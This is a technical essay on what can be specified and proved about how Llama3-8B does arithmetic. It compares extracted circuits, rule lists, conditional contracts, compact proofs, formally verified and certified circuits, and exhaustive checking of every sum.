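Language models can now do some of the translating. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), AI agents turned networks that play the video game Breakout into Python programs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each written the weights for one such network directly. Astra's network uses 4 per cent of its weights, and its decision units always switch fully on or off, so the extracted programs match it on every board state, including impossible ones. The units in Opus 5.5's network have much smaller weights, and its exact rules cover only states that can occur in a real game. Both networks were deliberately designed. A network trained in the ordinary way for the same game uses nearly all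 its weights, most of them small, which is much closer to the situation in Llama.

None of this work extracts a program for arithmetic from a pretrained language model. Huang and colleagues think language models might contain short sub-programs for individual tasks, but leave that question open.

### Three ways to specify addition

We can ask what a written specification of Llama3-8B's addition would contain even without an extracted program. Let D be the set of all pairs of whole numbers whose sum is at most 1,000, so that each operand and the answer are single tokens.

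A functional statement gives only the result: "for every pair in D, the model answers *a* + *b*." It is easy to read and does not mention neurons. Anyone can test it by running the model on all 501,501 pairs, without finding a circuit. The statement is false because the model makes mistakes, but adding an error rate or shrinking D to exclude the mistakes would fix it. A circuit might suggest where to draw the boundary, which would still need to be confirmed by testing.

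A rule-by-rule statement lists what triggers each neuron and how the neuron changes the answers' scores. One entry might read "if the sum is between 250 and 259, raise the scores of 250 to 259 by 0.2". This is the natural form for a bag of heuristics, but it is long. Nikankin and colleagues identified 3,200 important neurons for addition, and each can affect any of 1,001 answers. The table compares how many numbers several descriptions contain, for D and for the smaller domain where both operands are at most 300.

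| Description | Sums up to 1,000 | Operands up to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to every sum | 501,501 | 90,601 |
| Each neuron's effect on every answer | 3,203,200 | 1,923,200 |
| Each neuron's activation on every sum | 1.6 billion | 290 million |
| A label for each neuron, with four numbers per label | 12,800 | 12,800 |
| "*a* + *b*", with a list of the model's errors | about 45,000 | about 8,200 |

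Listing just the neurons' effects on the answers takes more than six times as many numbers as a complete table of the model's answers to D. These effects are also useless without the neurons' activations on each sum. Running the model would provide the activations, but the specification would then contain the model it is supposed to describe.

Labels solve the length problem but make the specification less accurate. The four numbers could be the type of rule, the two ends of a range and a strength. Some of the neurons have no label, and even a labelled neuron may respond weakly to many of the sums its label covers. A single strength can't record this variation, which may decide the answer when the margin is small. Fitting each neuron's effects with Kantamneni and Tegmark's nine-part helix formula would be a compromise. It would take 28,800 numbers for the effects, but nobody has shown that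 it would preserve Llama's answers.

The last row of the table is the hardest to beat. Llama3-8B gets about 3 per cent of additions wrong when the operands go up to 300, or roughly 2,700 sums. Listing the two operands and the wrong answer for each takes about 8,200 numbers. The figure for D assumes the same error rate. This list is exact and shorter than the labels, and making it requires no interpretability research. A rule list has to offer something this list does not, such as predicting errors on sums nobody has run or identifying which errors share a cause.

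A conditional contract guarantees a correct answer only when stated conditions hold. In programming, a square-root function's contract might require a non-negative input (the precondition) and guarantee that the square of the output equals that input (the postcondition). For Llama, the precondition could include the model's internal state, as in "if the pair is in D and the last-digit neurons contribute at least a certain amount, the answer is *a* + *b*." Such a contract doesn't need to describe every rule, as long as its conditions indicate that the rules are working.

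Suppose a model gets 300 of 10,000 sums wrong, and the contract's condition holds for 9,000 of the sums, including 20 of the errors. The contract then covers 90 per cent of the sums, with an error rate of about 0.2 per cent. The other 1,000 sums contain 280 errors, and the user can send them to a calculator. The contract would still be false if it said the model is always right when the condition holds, so it needs either a stricter condition or a stated error rate.

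The condition is difficult to choose. "The correct answer has the highest score" would never fail, but checking it requires knowing the answer, as does Nikankin and colleagues' measure of support for the right answer. Circuit use can be measured without the answer, but de Varda and colleagues found that low use was a better sign of failure than high use was of success, and a contract depends on the sign of success. A condition on particular neurons also applies to only one set of weights. After further training, someone would have to establish it again, whereas a functional statement could stay the same and only need retesting.

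For a bag of heuristics, the contract seems the most promising of the three forms, because it allows the model to be unreliable on some sums and doesn't need to list every rule. But no one has yet found a condition that makes it work for arithmetic.

### A record is not a requirement

Suppose Llama3-8B answers 168 instead of 158 to 226 - 68, and a researcher extracts a perfectly accurate description of how it subtracts. The description also gives 168, so if the researcher uses it as the specification, the model passes. This check is circular because any model satisfies an accurate description of what it does.

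Michaud and colleagues avoided the problem in two ways. They extracted programs only from networks that had solved the task perfectly in testing, so the record and the requirement agreed on every tested input. They also checked the binary adder against the mathematical definition of addition, which doesn't depend on the network. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid the problem by having people write the specification. The extracted algorithm is then a candidate for the code and still has to meet that specification.

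That works for arithmetic, where the requirement fits on one line. It is harder for tasks that nobody can define precisely, such as judging whether an essay is persuasive. An extracted description would be most useful for those tasks, because people have none of their own, but they would also have no independent standard for finding its errors.

A record can still be useful without being a standard. Programmers who inherit old software often write tests that record its current behaviour, including mistakes, so that they notice if an update changes something. A record of Llama's subtraction could similarly help detect changes after fine-tuning. A list of answers would be enough to detect changed answers, but a record of the neurons could reveal a change that doesn't affect those answers, for example if the neuron for results between 150 and 180 had stopped firing and others had compensated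 for it. Subtractions that depend on the same neuron but have smaller margins might fail next.

Comparing the record with the requirement also helps establish a domain of validity. If the two agree on all subtractions with results below 100 and disagree on some with larger results, a user knows where to trust the model. But there are two domains to establish, one where the description matches the model and one where the model meets the requirement. For example, the rules for Opus 5.5's Breakout network match it exactly on states that can occur in a game, but that doesn't show whether the network makes good moves in those states. If a specification gives only one domain, the reader has to guess which it is.

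### Several descriptions of the same network

Two researchers could extract different descriptions from one model, and both could pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

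They first looked for circuits and found 85 different parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logical operations in 536 consistent ways on average. They then took two candidate formulas and looked for neurons that behaved like the formulas' intermediate values when activations were swapped. They found 159 perfect matches, covering both formulas. The network had more than 45,000 valid explanations, most of which contradicted one another about which algorithm the network used or where.

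The number of circuit interpretations depends on the network and the task. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once lowered the number, at least up to four operations. Llama3-8B is vastly larger than these networks, which suggests more interpretations, but its task is much more demanding, which suggests fewer. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit by chance. Half a million additions would rule out far more of them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may not have this problem, but they argue that anyone who believes so should show why.

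In arithmetic, it is easy to construct two rule lists that make the same predictions. A rule that adds 1 to the scores of 150 to 180 is equivalent to a pair of rules that add 1 to 150-165 and 1 to 166-180. Ablation could distinguish them if the two halves belonged to different neurons. Zhang, Bi and colleagues give a subtler case, from a model that simulates a spring. Its usual program was

*yₜ* = *yₜ*₋₁ − *yₜ*₋₂ + *xₜ*.

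When they blocked access to the two most recent outputs, the model learned

*yₜ* = −*yₜ*₋₃ + *xₜ* + *xₜ*₋₁

instead. Substituting the first formula into itself gives the second, so they describe the same motion, but a researcher who looked for *yₜ*₋₁ in the second model's working would not find it.

A functional statement doesn't have this problem, because it makes no claim about the mechanism, but a rule list is fully subject to it. A contract can have the problem too, when two internal conditions hold on the same test sums but only one of them holds on a new sum.

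Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. This is mostly right for a specification. If a hundred rule lists give the same answer to every sum in D, a user can pick any of them. But the lists may still disagree outside D, just as "addition" and "quus" agree on small numbers and diverge on large ones. Whether a list can be used beyond the tested domain therefore depends on whether it is true of the model.

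### Checking the steps as well as the answers

More demanding tests can eliminate some of the rival descriptions. Palumbo and colleagues propose four, which they call axioms. The researcher divides the network into stages and writes a readable program with the same number of steps. Two translations connect them. One, α, turns the network's activations into the program's values, for instance by reading "last digit 8" from a vector. The other, γ, turns the program's values back into activations. The axioms require the following:

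| | From the start up to a given stage | One stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Same internal values** | The program's value matches the network's after translation. | A single program step, given the network's own translated input, produces the matching value. |
| **Same final answer** | The network still gives its original answer if the program replaces everything up to that stage. | The network still gives its original answer if the program replaces only that stage. |

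Each must hold with an error rate of at most ε. Written out, the requirement in the top left is

Pr[ α(network up to stage *i*) = program up to step *i* ] ≥ 1 − ε for every *i*.

The two columns differ because errors accumulate. Suppose someone describes the 16 later layers of Llama3-8B one at a time, and each description is wrong on 2 per cent of sums. If the errors are independent and never cancel out, all 16 descriptions are right on only 72 per cent of sums.

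Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer that determines whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. According to their interpretation, the model first separates the formula into clauses, then tries possible combinations (at most 32) of true and false for the variables. To explain the first half of the model, they developed new ways of analysing its attention patterns. For the second half, they had to fit decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, to the neurons' behaviour.

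Applying this to a bag of heuristics would be harder. The axioms compare values for exact equality, so the program has to use discrete values, but a neuron's support for 158 is continuous. A researcher would have to divide that support into levels such as weak, medium and strong, and would lose some of the detail that determines the answer when candidates have nearly equal support.

Sampling also limits how small an ε one can establish. If 1,000 randomly chosen sums produce no violations, one can be 95 per cent confident that ε is at most about 0.3 per cent, which still allows about 1,500 violations in D. ε must be well below the model's own error rate to show that the program reproduces the model's mistakes.

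The axioms don't guarantee a useful description either. Palumbo and colleagues leave whether a program is readable to human judgement and let the researcher choose the stages. If the researcher treats all of Llama3-8B as one stage, a table of its 501,501 answers satisfies all four axioms with ε = 0. Dividing the network into more stages makes the test harder to pass and more informative about the mechanism, so ε means little unless the researcher also reports the number of stages.

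## What can be proved about an extracted circuit or specification?

Suppose a researcher has found a circuit for subtraction in Llama3-8B and written its rules down. A proof about them has to hold for every subtraction in the domain, including those nobody has tried. There are three different claims it could establish:

- The circuit gives the same answers as the model.
- The written rules give the same answers as the circuit.
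- The model does what a written statement requires.

The first two claims can hold for a model that subtracts wrongly, and the third can hold even if the extracted circuit is wrong.

Errors add up from one claim to the next. If the circuit disagrees with the model on 1 per cent of subtractions and the rules disagree with the circuit on 2 per cent, the rules disagree with the model on at most 3 per cent. This limit holds only if both figures have been established, and the sampling tests of Palumbo and colleagues can estimate them but can't prove them.

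### How understanding shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved statements of the form "this model is right on at least 95 per cent of inputs". They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to give the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models get 99.92 per cent of the 16,777,216 possible sequences right.

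Each proof combines a theorem with a computation. The theorem shows that a program never overstates a model's accuracy, whatever the model's weights are, and the computation runs that program on one particular model. Nearly all of the proof's length comes from the run, so Gross and colleagues measure length by counting arithmetic operations. The simplest program tries every input sequence, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 141 trillion operations.

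Knowing how the model works allows a shorter program. The head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. Gross and colleagues proved that, in essence, a model of this type must get a sequence such as 12, 30, 45, 7 right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. These keep the 45 and the final 7 but use at most one other number, as in 12, 12, 45, 7 and 30, 30, 45, 7, so the program only has to check sequences with up to three different numbers.

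An even shorter program avoids looping over triples of numbers by grouping all numbers far enough below the maximum and assuming the worst case for the group.

| Program | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
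| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are equally accurate in every row, and only the accuracy that can be proved shrinks. The last two rows differ in how they handle a quantity that appears in two parts of the calculation. The cruder bound takes the worst case of each part separately, so the shared quantity can have two different values at once. The better bound moves most of that quantity into one part before taking the worst case.

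Gross and colleagues compare their method to ablation. A faithfulness test might replace the unexplained parts of a model with averages, but a proof has to assume they take the most harmful values possible. A better explanation therefore improves the bound, because it leaves less of the model to this worst-case assumption. Among proofs of about the same length, the bounds tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

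Small errors can still ruin a proof. The head's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and one pattern in the product is about 620 times stronger than the next. Replacing the finished product with that pattern alone does little harm. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying takes less computation, but the proof must then allow for the worst way the leftover errors could combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a network. They identify this as a main obstacle to proofs about larger models and suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about typical cases.

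### What a wrong explanation does to a proof

A later study applied the method to networks for which researchers had already published conflicting explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 small networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 reorderings and so 14,400 possible inputs. Their program has four steps:

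1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the smallest margin the idealised network could have on each input.
3. Calculate how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs on which the margin is larger than the difference.

The explanation implies a symmetry that makes the idealised network's margin the same on every input, so checking one input is enough. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, but it proved nothing for about half, many of which work differently from the explanation.

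A wrong explanation can only weaken the guarantee, not make it false, because the program checks everything against the real weights. An earlier explanation of the same type of network gave a bound of zero in every case. The evidence for it had come from causal interventions, so Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results pointed in the same direction. The same problem could affect arithmetic research, where much of the evidence also comes from interventions. But a bound of zero doesn't refute an explanation. The earlier one contained correct observations, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of it into a program may have been too pessimistic.

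*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations, since the tightness of the bound measures accuracy and the length of the proof measures simplicity. A list of 3,200 rules would probably need a long proof. A tight bound would also be hard to get, because step 3 has to allow for an error in every rule.

### Forty small uncertainties

Suppose a rule list gives 40 neurons a combined margin of 2.0 for 158 over 168 on 226 - 68, with each neuron's contribution accurate to within 0.1. In the worst case, the list overstates every contribution by 0.1, which adds up to 40 × 0.1 = 4.0, and the real margin is −2.0. The list therefore doesn't prove that the model answers 158.

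The worst case is unlikely if the errors are independent. If each one is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, their total is typically about 0.1 × √40 ≈ 0.63, and they would erase the margin about once in 900 times. The researcher would therefore have good reason to expect 158 but could not prove it.

To prove it, the researcher would need to know each contribution to within less than 0.05. With 3,200 neurons and the same margin, the limit would be about 0.0006. The worst-case total grows in proportion to the number of rules, while the typical total grows only with its square root, so a proof gets harder as the list gets longer. Omitted neurons add to the worst case. If each of the 226,176 late-layer neurons outside the circuit could shift the margin by 0.001, together they could shift it by as much as 226.

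A researcher also cannot assume that the errors are independent, because many heuristic neurons may depend on the same internal estimate of the answer's size. If that estimate is too high on 226 - 68, they could all favour 168 together, and the total would be much closer to 4.0 than to 0.63.

An orderly mechanism would be easier to handle. Suppose the margin depended on only five quantities, such as positions on four circles and a rough size, and an error in each could change it by at most 0.1. The worst case would be 0.5, and the margin of 2.0 would be safe. The researcher would first have to prove that the neurons' combined output stays close to the five-quantity formula, which none of the work on circles has done for a language model. (Wu and colleagues mention a study by Yip and others that used a related insight to bound the errors of small networks trained on modular addition.)

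The worst-case error also grows with the number of steps in a description. If each of 50 steps is wrong on up to 2 per cent of sums, the whole description could be wrong on every sum.

### Circuits that provably match the model

Researchers can also prove that a circuit's output stays close to the model's without interpreting the circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) looks for circuits with three kinds of guarantee. Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all slight alterations of an image. Patching robustness means that it stays within the tolerance when the rest of the network is set to any values that an input in a given region could produce. Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts.

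The check for input robustness combines the full network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds both the same input. A neural network verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs can never differ by more than the tolerance. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, removing a component if the verifier can prove that the circuit still matches the full network without it.

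Hadad and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers. They used single neurons as components for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other images. For comparison, they ran the same search with a check on sampled inputs instead of the proof.

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold across the whole region | Average components, sampled / proved | Average time per proved circuit |
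|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits all hold across the region, by construction, and are only slightly larger. The sampled search took less than a second on average, while proving patching robustness took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or averages as replacement values had this robustness. This supports the concern of Miller and colleagues that a circuit can depend on the researcher's choice of replacement values.

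Minimality is tricky to define because components can cancel each other out. When two do, removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. A search that tries one component at a time can therefore stop too early. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a matching circuit never stops it from matching, and they give conditions that guarantee this property. Finding the smallest possible circuit requires a slower search.

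The method doesn't carry over easily to arithmetic in Llama3-8B. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Continuous regions also suit images better than numbers. An image can become slightly brighter, but there is no token between 226 and 227. A region around the vector for 226 would contain many vectors that no prompt produces, and it might not include the vector for 227.

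### Circuits that don't depend on the choice of prompts

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that a circuit stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces a few of the prompts used to find it. The method deletes prompts at random, searches for a circuit using the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if it appears in nearly all the runs. A theorem converts this consistency into a number of prompt changes that will not alter the circuit, with 99.9 per cent confidence. The method works with any technique for finding circuits, and reusing intermediate results keeps the computation to about 2.4 times that of a single search.

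For GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with far fewer connections (58 per cent fewer on the name task). But a stable circuit may not behave like the model. On a harder version of the name task with unfamiliar prompts, GPT-2 small was right 79 per cent of the time and the certified circuit 91 per cent. Anani and colleagues treat the higher accuracy as an advantage, but it is a defect for predicting the model's errors, because the circuit and the model must disagree on at least 12 per cent of those prompts.

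The method could also discard real parts of a bag of heuristics. Anani and colleagues regard unstable components as often spurious, and their image examples support this. In arithmetic, however, a component may be unstable because its rule applies to few prompts. For example, a neuron might respond only to subtractions with results ending in 64, and a search might find it whenever at least one such subtraction is present. The settings used for images delete each example with a probability of 0.6 and keep only components that appear in more than 95 per cent of runs. To keep the neuron under these settings, the method would need about seven of these subtractions in the prompt set, which would take nearly 800 random prompts. With only 100, it would probably leave the neuron out.

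### Replacement networks in language models

The closest work to a formal guarantee for language-model interpretations concerns networks that replace parts of the model, as in *Circuit Tracing*. Ladner and Althoff (2026) study two types in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual-stream vector from a small number of active features, each with a readable label. A transcoder does the same for an MLP's output.

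They call a replacement δ-equivalent to the model on a set of internal vectors if, for every vector *H* in the set,

largest coordinate of |model(*H*) − replacement(*H*)| ≤ δ.

For an autoencoder, model(*H*) is just *H*, the vector it has to reconstruct. The set is a box around the vectors the model produces for a chosen word when words in the sentence are swapped for synonyms. A verifier looks for the smallest δ it can prove for the whole box. A separate search looks for inputs where the difference is large, so the true maximum lies between the largest difference found and the proved δ.

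In GPT-2, the replacements differed substantially from the model at every layer. At layer 1, the verifier typically proved a δ below 1 for the autoencoder, but Ladner and Althoff note that differences of this size also occur in the model itself when the wording changes. The proved δ grew in later layers, and so did the worst differences that the search found, so the growth can't be due only to the verifier's overestimates.

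Training an autoencoder to keep the provable gap small reduced the proved δ at layer 6 by about 90 per cent. The bound was still loose, with a median of 50.5, while the boxes typically extend only 0.69 from their centre in any coordinate. For a quarter of the test sentences, the bound exceeded 870.

The proof guaranteed much less about the labels that people would read. Of the 20 most active features for a sentence, only two or three were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout the box. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, because swapping a single word for a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21 per cent of the time.

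These guarantees apply to each layer separately and only near the given sentences. Ladner and Althoff build each box from recorded vectors instead of tracing every possible input through the earlier layers. A proof for the whole model would have to show that everything one layer can produce falls inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box is about five times too small, and Ladner and Althoff describe a whole-model proof as a "vision". A bound on an internal vector also doesn't determine the answer, since later layers could magnify a small difference. The checks take only about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop, and they also work for a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

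### Checking every sum

For short arithmetic, a much simpler proof is to run the model on every problem, since the domain is finite. This gives the exact accuracy and a complete list of errors, without a circuit. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so Llama3-8B needs about 64 billion operations for a four-token prompt. A graphics processor that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would run all 45,451 subtractions between 0 and 300 in half a minute, and all 810,000 additions of two three-digit numbers in about ten minutes.

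The researcher tested one set of weights, one prompt format and one rule for choosing the answer, and the guarantee covers only that combination. Different hardware can produce slightly different logits, so the model's answer to a sum might change if the top two candidates are nearly tied. Recording the gap between the top two logits for each sum would identify these cases.

The same approach can settle the claims about the circuit and the written rules. A researcher could run the circuit on all 45,451 subtractions, apply the rules to each one, and compare both sets of answers with the model's. This would measure error agreement exactly. Patching robustness can also be checked this way if the replacement values come from other subtractions in the domain. There are about 2.1 billion ways to pair a subtraction with a source of replacement values, and the same processor would take about two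 weeks to test them all.

Exhaustive checking becomes impractical as the numbers get longer. There are a trillion pairs of numbers with up to six digits, and running Llama3-8B on all of them would take about 35 years on one processor, or 13 days on a thousand. With ten digits, there are 100 million times as many pairs. A compact proof would be most valuable here, but it requires a mechanism simple enough that an argument can replace checking most of the cases. Gross and colleagues had such a mechanism for a single attention head, but nobody has one for long addition in a pretrained language model. The alternative is random sampling, which estimates the error rate but can miss a rare pattern of carries.

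Checking every word problem is feasible only if the wording is fixed. A template such as "Anna has 226 apples and gives away 68", with 100 names, 50 objects and every subtraction up to 300, has about 227 million versions. At 30 tokens each, the processor would need about two weeks to run them all. If users can phrase the question however they like, the possible questions cannot be listed, and there is no agreed boundary on the inputs a verifier should cover. A researcher can still sample from a stated collection of questions and report an error rate for it, or prove how one layer behaves near a particular sentence. No current method proves that a language model of Llama's size will answer every freely worded question correctly.
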